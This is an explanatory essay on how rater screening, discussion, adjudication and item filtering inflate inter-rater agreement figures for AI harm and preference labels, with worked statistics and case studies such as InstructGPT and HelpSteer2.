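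Two raters' labels are statistically independent when knowing one rater's labels doesn't help you predict the other's. Working separately doesn't make labels independent in this sense. Two careful raters who respond to the same property will produce closely related labels, and alpha is meant to detect that relation.

Hayes and Krippendorff add that the items should be independent, which is easy to overlook with conversations. Suppose two raters each label ten turns of one conversation, and both decide at turn two that the user is planning a burglary. They may then flag every later turn because of that impression. A single judgment would then appear in the data as nine matches, or as nine mismatches if only one rater made it. The coefficient can move in either direction, and a confidence interval that treats the turns as independent items will be too narrow.

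The instructions must be written, identical for everyone, and the only guidance the raters have. If some raters work from an older version, agreement falls for a reason unrelated to how hard harm is to recognise. Knowledge that raters share outside the instructions raises agreement instead. Krippendorff warns against choosing coders from among close acquaintances or people with a stake in the study's result. People who wrote the guidelines pose a similar problem, because they know what they meant by a phrase like "dangerous detail" and will agree about it even if a stranger would misread it. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, advise researchers not to serve as coders if they can avoid it.

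Raters should also be replaceable. Hayes and Krippendorff ask for observers who are common enough to be found elsewhere, and Krippendorff adds that their abilities should represent those of the people who will rely on the data. Raters can still be specialists. A developer who wants labels on medical answers should hire pharmacists but must then say so, because the figure predicts how well other pharmacists would agree and may be badly wrong for other people. If the raters share something unstated, such as a clinical school or a political outlook, the figure will be higher than it would be for a mixed group, and readers won't know which people it applies to.

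Feng and Zhao doubt that raters are ever fully interchangeable. They say that people's abilities vary a good deal when a task is complex or depends on culture, even with the best training and instructions. Many harm labels depend on culture, so it seems safer to test whether raters are interchangeable, by adding more of them, than to assume they are. Krippendorff himself cautions that two coders may be too few to reflect the variety of people who will use the data.

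The items in the reliability sample must cover the variety of the material. Lovejoy, Watson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Reporting of Reliability in Published Content Analyses*, point out that a sample can represent the material as a whole and still fail to represent the categories. Their example is a study of crime on television news whose reliability sample includes only one incident of domestic terrorism. Each coder makes only one decision about that category, which is too few to test it. With harm labels, a sample can miss a category entirely. If 1% of responses concern self-harm, a random sample of 100 contains one such response on average, and 37% of samples contain none. The coefficient from a sample with none may be correct for the other topics, but it doesn't measure agreement on self-harm. The remedy Lovejoy and colleagues take from Krippendorff is to draw a random sample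 within each category.

Krippendorff allows training, but he wants another team to be able to repeat it. Forty hours of training can be repeated if the slides, worked examples and answer key are saved, but not if it was all conversation. Conversation may raise agreement just as much, and Krippendorff lists thorough but undocumented training among the practices that make agreement deceptively high.

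Raters can still discuss their labels while researchers are revising the instructions, and this is useful because it exposes gaps in the wording. Lombard and colleagues recommend informal practice rounds during the revision, then a pilot test, and then a final test on a sample from the full study. Raters work without consultation in both tests, and the paper should publish the agreement figure from the final one. That figure is weaker evidence if the same people took part in the practice discussions, because they remember how they settled each argument even if no one wrote it down.

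### How much of this researchers report

Lombard and colleagues examined 200 content analyses published in the communication literature from 1994 to 1998. Only 137 (69%) reported anything about reliability, and even those often omitted what a reader would need to check the conditions.

| Information | Share of the 137 articles that omitted it |
|---|---|
| Amount of training | 86% |
| Whether or how researchers resolved disagreements | 74% |
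| Reliability of individual variables | 59% |
| Size of the reliability sample | 38% |
| Number of coders in the reliability test | 9% |

Another 15 articles, or 11%, stated that coders discussed specific items during the reliability test. That is probably a minimum, since researchers who allowed discussion had no particular reason to mention it. The figure is also unreliable because the survey's two coders agreed on 92% of articles for this question, but alpha was only 0.33. The survey still counted the question as reliable because it accepted any variable with at least 90% agreement when alpha fell short of 0.70. An older survey of 163 studies of news, cited by Lombard and colleagues, found similar omissions. More than 80% of those studies did not mention training, and roughly 55% did not say whether coders worked independently or by consensus.

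In *Reliability in Content Analysis*, Krippendorff (2004) responded mainly to the survey's discussion of coefficients. He wrote that it revealed numerous misconceptions about how they behave, and proposed three conditions a statistic must meet to serve as an index of reliability. But even the best statistic can't make up for badly collected labels. Hayes and Krippendorff later put proper data collection ahead of their list of what makes a good coefficient.

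Practice has improved since then, at least in what is easy to count. Lovejoy and colleagues studied 581 articles published in three leading journals from 1985 to 2010 and found that most did not test reliability on a random sample or on all the material, and did not clearly explain how they had chosen the items. *Three Decades of Reliability in Communication Content Analyses*, which extends the period to 2014 and covers 672 articles, found that more researchers were reporting chance-corrected coefficients and a figure for every variable, with slight declines in the most recent years. Better reporting doesn't show that fewer coders conferred.

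Even specialists in the method find the conditions hard to meet. Lovejoy and colleagues coded the material themselves because it was technical and they couldn't afford to hire others. Two of them designed the protocol, and two others, who had trained with one of the designers, did the main coding. They explained this in the paper, so readers can allow for it.

### When two readings are both right

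All these conditions are for a test that treats disagreement as error. In *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023) argue that some disagreement accurately reflects the text, and they describe three ways this happens.

A text may give coders too little information. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a reader of an Israeli news site asked whether it wasn't strange that the doctors and nurses hadn't yet been infected and died. Whether this refers to a conspiracy theory depends on what the coder assumes the reader meant. Other texts have several meanings, like the slogan "It's the economy, stupid", which is about both economics and politics. Sometimes the meaning is clear, but the categories allow two ways to record it. One coder may record a prediction that a candidate "will likely not win" as a likely defeat, and another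 as an unlikely victory. The coders understood the prediction the same way, but the coefficient counts their labels as a mismatch.

Similar cases can arise with harm labels. Someone who asks how long a person can survive without food may be writing a novel or starving themselves. A response that explains how to track a former partner's phone fits both "privacy" and "harassment", so raters who can choose only one label will split between them.

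The usual response to such splits is to tighten the instructions until coders agree, which Baden and colleagues describe as "buying reliability at the cost of validity". They report that in a study of conspiracy theories in readers' comments, only a tiny fraction of posts referred to the theories unambiguously. Coders told to count only explicit claims would probably have agreed well but missed most of the material. They would also have missed some kinds of posts more than others, because people are vaguest about the things they expect to be punished for. This is a serious problem for safety labels, since users who want dangerous help have good reason to disguise the request. The other options besides tightening the instructions are to drop the category as unreliable or to measure something simpler.

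Defenders of the standard can accept much of this. Krippendorff did not believe that every text has a single meaning, and *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data* (2004) presents a tool for testing the reliability of multiple interpretations. Baden and colleagues also cite a 2016 paper by Krippendorff and Craggs that rejects making coders record only the most prominent of several attributes and instead lets them record all that apply. This would remove the disagreement over the phone-tracking response. Baden and colleagues object that it multiplies the decisions coders must make and loses any meaning that comes from the combination of attributes. They are right, but these drawbacks seem small for a list of harm categories.

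A better reply starts from Baden and colleagues' own claim that valid disagreement is replicable, meaning that the same texts divide coders, whoever the coders are. If a text splits one group of ten coders six to four, it should split a separate group of ten in roughly the same way. This still tests replicability, but it requires the split to replicate instead of a single label. The test needs the same conditions as before, especially the ban on communication, because coders who talk to each other are likely to settle on one reading and hide the ambiguity. The objection therefore counts against demanding one answer for every item, but it gives no reason to relax the rules about how coders work.

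A replicable split doesn't prove that both readings are right. If a text is so confusing that everyone guesses, both groups will divide about evenly. Vague instructions can also divide every group on the same items. Baden and colleagues suggest subtracting valid disagreement from the total before calculating reliability. But if researchers subtracted all disagreement specific to particular texts, they would improve their scores by writing worse instructions.

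Baden and colleagues also recommend reading the disagreements to see which reflect a legitimate alternative, and that step looks indispensable. Asking raters for a short reason would make it easier. Coherent reasons for opposite labels, like those the three psychiatrists gave for their ratings of chatbot responses, are some evidence of two readings, but an answer like "I wasn't sure" is not.

### A labelling operation with a chat room

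Suppose a developer hires thirty contractors to label responses as safe or harmful. The contractors share a chat room, where they post difficult items and compare opinions. A project lead answers their questions and runs a training session every Monday on the previous week's disagreements. After three months, three of the contractors label the same 500 responses, and the developer publishes an alpha of 0.85, with the original guidelines in an appendix.

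Even if nobody posted any of those 500 responses in the chat room, the three raters had spent three months learning how their colleagues judge similar ones. The lead's answers are in the chat history, not in the appendix. The Monday sessions could count as documented training if someone kept the materials and decisions, but otherwise nobody outside can repeat them. If new contractors match the others poorly until they have attended several sessions, that suggests the sessions are supplying rules that the guidelines lack.

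The 0.85 still shows that these three now label consistently with one another, and a developer who only wants raters to apply the lead's policy may need little more. It does not show that the guidelines in the appendix produce these labels. It also does not describe the labels from the first month, which the contractors assigned before the lead had answered most of the questions.

Closing the chat room would be a mistake, because the questions show where the instructions fail. Krippendorff similarly advises researchers not to use the categories coders invent as data, but to treat them as suggestions for improving the instructions. The lead could answer each question by amending the guidelines, noting the date, and sending the affected items back for new labels.

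The developer could then recruit three new contractors who have the same stated qualifications but have never seen the chat. They would receive the final guidelines and the saved training materials, and would label a fresh sample, drawn from every type of harm, without contacting anyone. The developer should compare their labels with the original team's as well as with one another's. If alpha is about 0.85 in both comparisons, the guidelines and materials are enough to reproduce the labels. If the newcomers reach 0.85 with one another but only 0.60 with the team, the guidelines are clear but describe a different rule from the one the team follows. If the newcomers reach only 0.60 with one another, much of the original 0.85 probably came from the chat room, the lead and the Monday sessions.

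## How do discussion and adjudication change the number?

When raters disagree, someone usually has to choose which label to keep, because a training set or answer key normally holds only one label per item. This step, called adjudication, can improve the labels, but it replaces the independent judgments that an agreement statistic requires. Readers therefore need to know whether a team calculated its figure before or after settling the disagreements.

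### Four procedures

Teams mostly use four procedures, and many combine them.

| Procedure | Labels beforehand | Labels afterwards | When a coefficient means something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters discuss practice items, then label new ones | None on the new items | One independent label from each rater | After labelling, though it describes raters who had that discussion |
| Raters discuss the items they disagreed on | One independent label from each rater | One agreed label, or a revised label from each rater | Before the discussion |
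| A third person decides the disputed items | Two independent labels | One final label | Before the third person decides |
| The majority wins | Three or more independent labels | One final label | Before the vote |

The two raters who each flagged 50 of 1,000 responses had 25 flags in common, for an alpha of 0.47. If they meet and settle all 50 disputes, their labels match on every response and alpha rises to 1, whatever they decide. The final set would have 75 harmful responses if they always settled on "harmful" and 25 if they always settled on "safe". If they settle only 40 disputes, half in each direction, alpha could be 0.89, and the rise from 0.47 would reflect only how many disputes they had settled.

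A three-way agreement coefficient is meaningless if it includes labels from a third person who settles disputes. That person labels only the items on which the two raters disagreed and, when the choice is harmful or safe, always agrees with exactly one of them. The third person can instead label all the items without seeing the other answers, but the procedure is then a majority vote.

Resolving disagreements by majority vote doesn't change the agreement that the team has already measured. Krippendorff makes this point in a remark quoted by Halpin (2024) in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, adding that it may make researchers "feel better about their data." To find out how stable the final labels are, a team would need a second panel to vote on the same items.

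### Where OpenAI's 95% came from

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early use of RLHF at OpenAI, in which people compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The work resembled the imaginary operation with a chat room. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few hired raters, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. New raters practised on shared comparisons and sometimes learned which summary the researchers had chosen, and why. Later they could discuss difficult pairs in a chat room. The instructions listed the qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance but gave no firm rule for trading them off, a skill raters would "pick up" through practice and feedback.

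The appendix also reports how often the researchers agreed with one another:

- about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same tuned model;
- about 80% on the easiest, where one summary came from a model and the other from a person;
- about 95% "in cases where we discussed the comparisons with each other".

The 95% agreement after discussion is 15 to 30 percentage points higher than the 80% and 65% figures, but the difference may not be due to discussion alone, because we don't know whether the sets of pairs were comparable. The 65% and 80% figures cover particular types of pair, while the 95% figure covers pairs of any type that the researchers had discussed. Stiennon and colleagues don't say how many pairs they discussed, how they chose them, or whether they had recorded their separate answers first.

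Easy pairs probably don't explain the whole difference, since agreement on even the easiest type was only 80%, and people tend to discuss the cases they find hard. If the discussed pairs were typical, with agreement of 65% to 80% beforehand, discussion settled between 75% and 86% of the disputes, assuming it created no new ones. If the researchers discussed only pairs on which they had disagreed, agreement started at 0% and discussion settled 95% of the disputes. Either way, the 95% measures how well colleagues can persuade each other.

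Stiennon and colleagues also tested majority voting. On comparisons that several hired raters had judged, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three agreed 77% of the time. This is modest evidence that some of the disagreement was noise, because a majority of three would have done no better than one rater if all the disagreement had come from pairs that divide people evenly.

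### How many disputes can people settle?

To isolate the effect of discussion, researchers need labels for the same items before and after it, and a comparison group that reconsiders without talking. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) reports such an experiment with online workers. One task was to decide whether product reviews were sarcastic, with no definition of sarcasm. The other was to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, using an official definition.

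In the main condition, 316 people first labeled texts alone. The software then formed groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two, and the groups argued by text chat in two sessions. Each member then privately chose a label again, with "irresolvable" as a third option. After some people dropped out, 308 usable groups remained, with 206 split two to one and 102 split one to one.

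Schaekermann and colleagues counted a dispute as resolved only if everyone still in the group settled on the same one of the two original labels. They don't report the overall share of disputes resolved, but in groups that began two to one, roughly half ended with everyone on the majority's side. The rest either stayed divided or adopted the dissenter's label. So people could settle at least about half of these disputes, although the payment scheme may have helped. It offered a bonus when a whole group agreed on the expert answer, and in the end it paid every group that reached consensus on a label.

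Groups were less likely to reach consensus if members attributed the dispute to a vague definition, contradictory evidence in the text, or personal taste. The type of task made no clear difference, though disputes about sarcasm were, if anything, slightly easier to settle. Consensus was also less likely when members had written similar amounts. Talkative members may have worn the others down, but perhaps they often had the better argument, since consensus answers were more often correct when one member had written much more than the others.

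On 25 sentences with known answers, people who had discussed their disputes were more accurate than people who only looked again or people who saw how others had voted. The comparison groups were small, with 24 and 26 people, and the scoring left out "irresolvable" answers, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. Still, the result suggests that hearing reasons helps more than seeing votes. When members thought a case needed more expertise, however, the group was more likely to agree on a wrong answer, perhaps because discussion can't supply knowledge that no member has.

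*Interrater Disagreement Resolution* (Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti, 2021) reports a much higher success rate. Two teams of academics labeled philosophical texts and then settled every dispute using a written procedure. One team judged whether paragraphs by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine contained evidence about his theory of knowledge, and began with a kappa of about 0.65. The other answered questions about the methods of articles in a history of philosophy journal, and began at about 0.71.

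For the journal articles, the team also recorded why they had disagreed:

| Cause | Share of disputes |
|---|---|
| A rater had treated equivalent cases differently | 62% |
| The task or guidelines were unclear | 21% |
| Raters had different levels of expertise | 10% |
| Simple slips | 7% |

By this count, more than two-thirds of the disputes were failures to apply a standard consistently, and none came from a text with two defensible readings. That is encouraging, but the raters diagnosed their own disputes after discussing them, and someone who gave way to a colleague might sincerely describe their earlier answer as an inconsistency. The procedure also aimed at complete agreement, while the online workers could privately declare a case irresolvable. Academics on a shared project also have more time and more reason to persist than strangers in a chat. These differences may explain much of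 the gap between resolving about half of the disputes and resolving all of them.

Social scientists use the term "negotiated coding" for discussing an item until everyone accepts a label, and they have long worried about how coders reach that agreement. Halpin describes "tit for tat" settlements in which one coder concedes an item because the other conceded the last one. A coder may also defer to whoever is more senior or feels more strongly, or give way because the deadline is close. Readers can't tell from the final labels whether any of this happened. Halpin suggests that a third party who knows both the subject and the method should settle disputes. Oortwijn and colleagues advise strongly against giving anyone that power, because a forced decision hides the flaw in the task that caused the dispute. Both concerns are reasonable, and requiring the third party to give a written reason and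 amend the guidelines would address most of what worries each side.

### A newcomer joins the team

As in the chat-room example, raters can also carry what they learned in discussion into the next batch. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides some incidental evidence of this. Three raters labeled news extracts and Reddit posts in several rounds, settling disagreements through discussion and revising the guidelines along the way. Between the second and third rounds, a PhD student replaced a professor.

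| Raters who gave the same label | Round 2 (120 texts) | Round 3 (150 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 61.7% | 39.3% |
| The two who stayed | 68.3% | 69.3% |
| The third rater and one who stayed | 70.0% | 54.0% |
| The third rater and the other who stayed | 85.0% | 55.3% |

The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, and the returning raters found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Given those rates, all three could have agreed on at most 58% of the texts.

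According to counts reconstructed from the published figures, the newcomer flagged 100 texts, including 38 of the 45 that one returning rater flagged and 35 of the 37 that the other did. If the newcomer had picked those 100 texts at random, two-thirds of the total, the expected overlaps would have been about 30 and 25. The newcomer therefore flagged most of what the others considered stigma and many more texts besides, which suggests a lower threshold rather than general confusion.

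The returning pair's steady 69% agreement overstates how similar their judgments were, since they flagged only 18 texts in common. Cohen's kappa is 0.23 between them, and 0.19 and 0.24 between the newcomer and each of them. Scott's pi, which penalizes differences in flag rates more than kappa does, is still 0.23 for the returning pair but only 0.08 and 0.10 for the newcomer with each of them. Apart from how readily they flagged a text, the newcomer resembled the returning raters about as closely as they resembled each other. In round 3, the returning raters mainly shared a sense of how much stigma to expect.

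They may have acquired that sense by working through earlier texts together, but there are other possible explanations:

- **Seniority.** A student replaced a professor. But the team consisted of two professors and two PhD students, so one of the returning raters must also have been a student.
- **A new rule.** Round 3 introduced an instruction to flag texts that display stigma and not texts that merely discuss it. The newcomer may have read it differently. The paper gives two versions, and they differ on whether a text that simply describes someone else's stigmatizing act should count. The returning pair's agreement barely moved under the rule, though they could also have drawn on past discussions to interpret it.
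- **Different texts.** Each round used new material. If the texts had simply become harder, the returning pair would probably have agreed less too.
- **One person's outlook.** The newcomer may be someone who sees stigma readily and would have done so after any amount of discussion.

Baes and colleagues attribute the fall in agreement to the new rater, and the figures support this. But with only one newcomer, we can't tell whether that rater disagreed because they lacked the returning raters' shared history or because of a personal tendency. The figures also don't show that the newcomer was wrong. If the returning raters had learned their threshold by talking to each other, the newcomer's labels may better reflect how outsiders would read the codebook.

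It would help to have several more newcomers label the same 150 texts from the codebook alone. If most of them flagged about two-thirds, the written threshold would be lower than the one the returning raters use. If most flagged about a quarter, the original newcomer would be unusual. If their rates varied widely, the codebook would not set a threshold. The departed professor could also label the texts to test whether the new rule or the new material contributed to the fall.

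### Better labels with a worse coefficient

Adjudication is still useful because disagreements are an easy way to find errors. Suppose two raters each mislabel 100 of 1,000 responses, and their errors are independent. They disagree on about 180 responses and are both wrong on about 10. An adjudicator who decides every dispute correctly reduces the errors from 100 to about 10. If the raters instead make the same 100 errors, they agree on everything, so the adjudicator reviews nothing and all 100 errors remain.

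The pair with 82% agreement ends up with 99% of its labels correct, while the pair with 100% agreement ends up with 90% correct. A team can therefore have good reason to prefer adjudicated labels even when its initial coefficient was poor. But their quality depends on the adjudicator being right, which the coefficient doesn't measure before or after adjudication. Because adjudicators usually see only disputed items, it makes sense to mix in some that the raters agreed on.

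Disputes also expose gaps in the instructions. The team reading Quine disagreed about paragraphs in which he described other philosophers' views without giving his own. After discussion, they added a rule that such paragraphs do not count as evidence. A harm policy could have a similar gap if it doesn't cover responses that quote dangerous advice to criticise it. Chen and Zhang (2023) send items with a lot of disagreement to deliberation, which produces new guidelines, and add context to ambiguous items. This distinction is sensible because discussion can't supply missing facts about who is asking.

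Once a team has changed a definition, it needs to review all the labels, including those the raters agreed on. The raters who judged journal articles discovered that they had different ideas of a "wide-scope" historical claim, and kappa on the questions about such claims was only about 0.45. They resolved the individual disputes, but Oortwijn and colleagues point out that the items the raters had agreed on might also be labeled differently under a clearer definition.

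To measure the reliability of adjudicated labels, a second team can repeat the whole process on the same items, from independent labels through to settlement, without contact with the first team. This is expensive, but agreement between the two sets of final labels shows whether the process gives repeatable results. Such a test needs a design like that of Schaekermann and colleagues, who had as many as 16 separate groups discuss the same text.

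### Testing the revised instructions

Once a team stops editing its instructions, it can test them by having new raters independently label a fresh sample, as in the chat-room example. The coefficient from this sample is the one to report for the revised instructions. The coefficient from before the revision still describes any labels the team has not redone.

Halpin recommends a weaker procedure, in which a manager revises the codebook if agreement falls short of the chosen threshold and the same coders relabel the same data, as many times as necessary. This is a good way to improve a codebook, but the final coefficient will be too high because the coders have already learned how the manager resolved the problems in those passages. Halpin notes that others, citing Krippendorff, would bring in a coder who has not yet worked with the data.

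Even fresh samples can mislead if a team keeps drawing them until one passes. Suppose the true alpha is 0.75, the threshold is 0.80, and each sample's estimate has a standard error of 0.05. Each sample has about a 16% chance of passing by luck, so a team that allows itself up to five attempts has about a 58% chance of passing without improving the instructions. Reporting every round avoids this problem.

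*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) shows that good reporting can be brief. Two people independently judged whether each passage really was insufficient to settle a scientific claim. They gave the same label to 236 of 250 examples (94.4%), with a kappa of 0.73 (interval 0.59 to 0.85), and then settled the other 14 together. For the 215 examples that both had judged insufficient, they also recorded how the evidence fell short, and these labels matched only 54.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.36. Qiu and colleagues could warn readers that these finer categories were comparatively subjective because they measured agreement before discussion. If they had measured it after a consensus meeting on every label, both agreement figures would have been 100%.

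## How does choosing the raters and the items raise agreement?

Raters who don't confer can still agree more than a new group would, because the developer chose them or chose which of their labels to keep. A developer can screen applicants, plant test questions, dismiss or refuse to pay raters whose labels differ from the others', drop disputed items, and leave out answers such as "tie" or "unsure". It can do all of this and still truthfully report that its raters worked independently.

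Some selection of raters is necessary, since some people click through a task without reading it. But removing dissenting raters usually raises agreement, as removing careless ones does, so the coefficient doesn't show which kind was removed.

### Hiring people who already agree

Suppose 60% of the applicants for a labelling job think criminal know-how inside a story is safe, and the other 40% think it is harmful. The developer hires people whose test answers match those of the researchers, who think it is safe. The test passes 90% of the applicants who agree with the researchers and 30% of the rest. Out of every 100 applicants, it passes 54 who agree and 12 who disagree, so 82% of those hired share the researchers' view.

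On items that divide the two views, applicants split 60/40, so two random applicants would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The people hired split 82/18, so two of them agree about 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²). Agreement rose even though nobody changed their mind and the instructions are no clearer. Another developer who gave the same instructions to unscreened raters would get 52% agreement.

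Developers often continue selecting raters after hiring them, by mixing gold questions, whose answers researchers have already fixed, into the ordinary work and dismissing raters who miss too many. If the gold questions include disputed stories and have the same pass rates as the test, 93% of the remaining raters hold view A, and agreement on the dividing items reaches 87%.

Overall agreement may barely rise. If the views differ on only a tenth of the items, a rise from 52% to 70% on those items adds less than two percentage points to the total. A reader would hardly notice that the labels on disputed items now mostly reflect one view.

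### InstructGPT's screened and unscreened raters

OpenAI screened its raters partly for agreement when it trained InstructGPT, an early model tuned with RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe four criteria:

- how often applicants agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings because they were toxic, sexual, violent or political, for example;
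- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of model responses;
- how well they answered sensitive prompts themselves, on a scale from 1 to 7;
- which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% for both kinds of agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but made the final choice subjectively, hiring about 40 people. They also hired a separate group through the same vendors without the screening test, and did not use its work as training data. The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5), and the unscreened raters 77.3% of the time (±1.3).

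If screening for agreement raises agreement, we might expect the screened group to score higher. The result shows that people from these vendors could reach this level without passing the test, but the test may still have raised agreement, because the groups may have differed in other ways. Ouyang and colleagues do not say whether both groups judged the same items, and Stiennon and colleagues had found that agreement could vary by 15 points depending on which summaries people compared. The instructions also changed from putting helpfulness first when raters labeled training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If the two figures come from different stages, the groups were applying different priorities.

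The screen may also have had little effect on overall agreement because only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained sensitive content. Even if screening had raised agreement on all of those from 52% to 70%, the overall figure would have risen by just over one percentage point. The researchers also asked about cultural groups to assemble a team with a broad range of knowledge, which could have made the team's views more varied.

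Ouyang and colleagues also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. This is good evidence that the models learned more than the habits of particular people. But if all five groups had passed the same screen, the experiment doesn't measure how well the models would predict the choices of rejected applicants. To measure that, a developer could hire some applicants regardless of their scores and have everyone label the same items.

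### Rejected work

Raters can also learn to agree if disagreement costs them money. Many labelling platforms let clients reject work, which can lower a worker's pay and approval rating. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) criticises platforms for letting clients do this "in seemingly arbitrary ways" and proposes stricter limits. Workers interviewed for *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) suggested they might avoid long studies because a late rejection could damage their record.

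In the news-comparison project described in *CrossNews-UA* (2025), workers earned $0.26 for an accepted assignment. If a majority-vote check rejected their answer but their written comments followed the instructions, they earned $0.15 and could appeal. Partial pay reduced the penalty, but a worker who expected to be in the minority still stood to lose 11 cents by answering honestly. After reviewing 346 papers, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Consensus Trap* that insecure workers put compliance with the client ahead of their own judgment to avoid such penalties. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because a worker who guesses the majority's answer gives the same label as one who believes it.

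Clients often have good reasons to reject work. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), in-house staff reviewed conversations written by outside workers. Of the conversations they rejected, 74% had at least one automated comment indicating that the writer had not followed the instructions. The other 26% may have had different faults. The study acknowledges that the reviewers may also have preferred their own style.

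### Dropping the items people dispute

Suppose raters agree 95% of the time on the easier 60% of items and 50% of the time on the harder 40%. Overall agreement is 77% (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%). If the researchers drop the harder items, agreement rises to 95%, although none of the remaining labels changed. The 95% is correct for the items they kept, but a model in use will also receive items like the ones they dropped.

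Researchers don't know in advance which items are difficult, so they drop the ones on which raters happened to disagree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, describes collecting three judgments for each preference comparison and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. If the raters must choose one of two responses, a two-to-one split is 67% agreement, so this rule keeps only unanimous pairs and guarantees 100% agreement in the final set.

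The rule also makes opinion look more one-sided than it is. The table shows how the rule affects items, by the share of a large pool that prefers the more popular response.

| Share of the pool preferring the more popular response | Chance that three raters are unanimous | Share of unanimous verdicts that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | 28% | 77% |
| 70% | 37% | 93% |
| 80% | 52% | 98% |

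A reward model trained on the surviving labels would see a 70–30 division of opinion as 93–7.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data set offers an unusually clear record of filtering. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had people score responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities. Weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 at first. It reached 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, kept only the three closest scores for each response, and removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. We can't tell how much each change contributed. But the last step only removed items, the 10% or so on which helpfulness scores were still more than two points apart:

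| Quality | Kappa before the last step | Kappa after it |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.387 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.536 | 0.548 |

The researchers selected items by their helpfulness scores alone. Kappa rose most for helpfulness and correctness, which had a correlation of 0.94, and barely changed for complexity and verbosity. We would expect this pattern if the gain came from the selection rather than from better judgment. Across all stages, the team and its vendor excluded about half of the labels collected.

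Keeping the closest scores can be an even stronger filter. If five people toss coins to label a response harmful or safe, at least three of them always match. If five people pick scores from 0 to 4 at random and researchers keep the closest three, weighted kappa is about 0.8, and the three scores are never more than two points apart. Kappa can therefore be high after such a filter even when the labels carry no information. These examples don't estimate the effect on HelpSteer2, because NVIDIA's raters were not guessing and most responses had only three raters.

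The filtering may still have been worthwhile for training. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 had the best overall score at the time on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two responses higher. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that some of the differences they removed could reflect personal preference. They published kappa at each stage, so readers can see how the filtering changed agreement.

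Dropping a few items inflates agreement only slightly. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI agents, dropped eight of 251 items after adjudication. Even if raters had never agreed on any of the eight, removing them would raise percent agreement by at most about three points.

### Ties and "unsure"

Removing ties is a form of item selection that readers can easily miss because it looks like routine data cleaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that expert raters agreed on 63% of 721 votes when ties counted as an answer, and on 81% of the 479 votes that remained without ties. These figures imply that they agreed on only about 27% of the other 242 votes.

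Some of the increase comes from having two possible answers instead of three, but Bennett's S, which corrects for that, still rises from 0.45 to 0.62. The 81% is how often people agree when both have a preference, and should be reported that way.

Ties are most common when the choice is hardest. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For closely matched models, the median share of ties was 21%. Discarding ties therefore gives "optimistic, best-case" estimates of how easily people can tell models apart. Anthropic also left ties and the weakest preferences out of its 2022 preference data, according to passages quoted in *Decoding Alignment* (2025). The HelpSteer3 scale has no neutral point, but the average of three scores could still round to zero. Wang and colleagues published those comparisons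 but left them out of reward-model training, which seems a good compromise.

An "unsure" answer on a harm label needs similar care. It may mean that the rater wasn't paying attention, or that the response really is borderline, and borderline responses are often the ones a safety team most needs to examine.

### Why developers can't keep everyone

Careless and fraudulent raters can seriously damage a data set. If careful raters would agree on 90% of items, but 15% of the team choose between two labels at random, average agreement between pairs of raters falls to 79%. Removing that 15% brings agreement back to 90%, which better reflects the quality of the instructions.

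In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, agreement on the first two batches of 1,000 posts was well below what the researchers expected. They discovered that several prolific workers were labelling without reading. Requiring a 98% approval rating had not kept these workers out, because many clients are reluctant to reject bad work. The researchers removed anyone who matched the majority of the other seven raters on fewer than 25% of posts, and had the affected posts labelled again. That threshold is low enough to keep most raters who sincerely disagreed with the majority. But a worker who clicked "neither" every time would have passed easily, since most posts were neither for nor against Brexit.

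The same problem is worse for harm labels. Suppose most raters flag the same 5% of responses. A rater who marks everything safe without reading agrees with them 95% of the time. A careful rater with a lower threshold, who flags those responses and another 10%, agrees with them only 90% of the time. A developer who removes the rater with the lowest agreement would remove the careful one.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested such filters on real data. In DICES-350, a safety data set, 123 people labeled the same 350 items, and earlier quality checks had identified 19 of the raters as spammers. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by average kappa with the others and removed them from the bottom up. This filter classified raters more accurately than removing nobody only when it removed fewer than about 10% of them. With larger cuts, it removed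 at least as many genuine raters as spammers. In a survey of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, no cutoff was more accurate than removing nobody.

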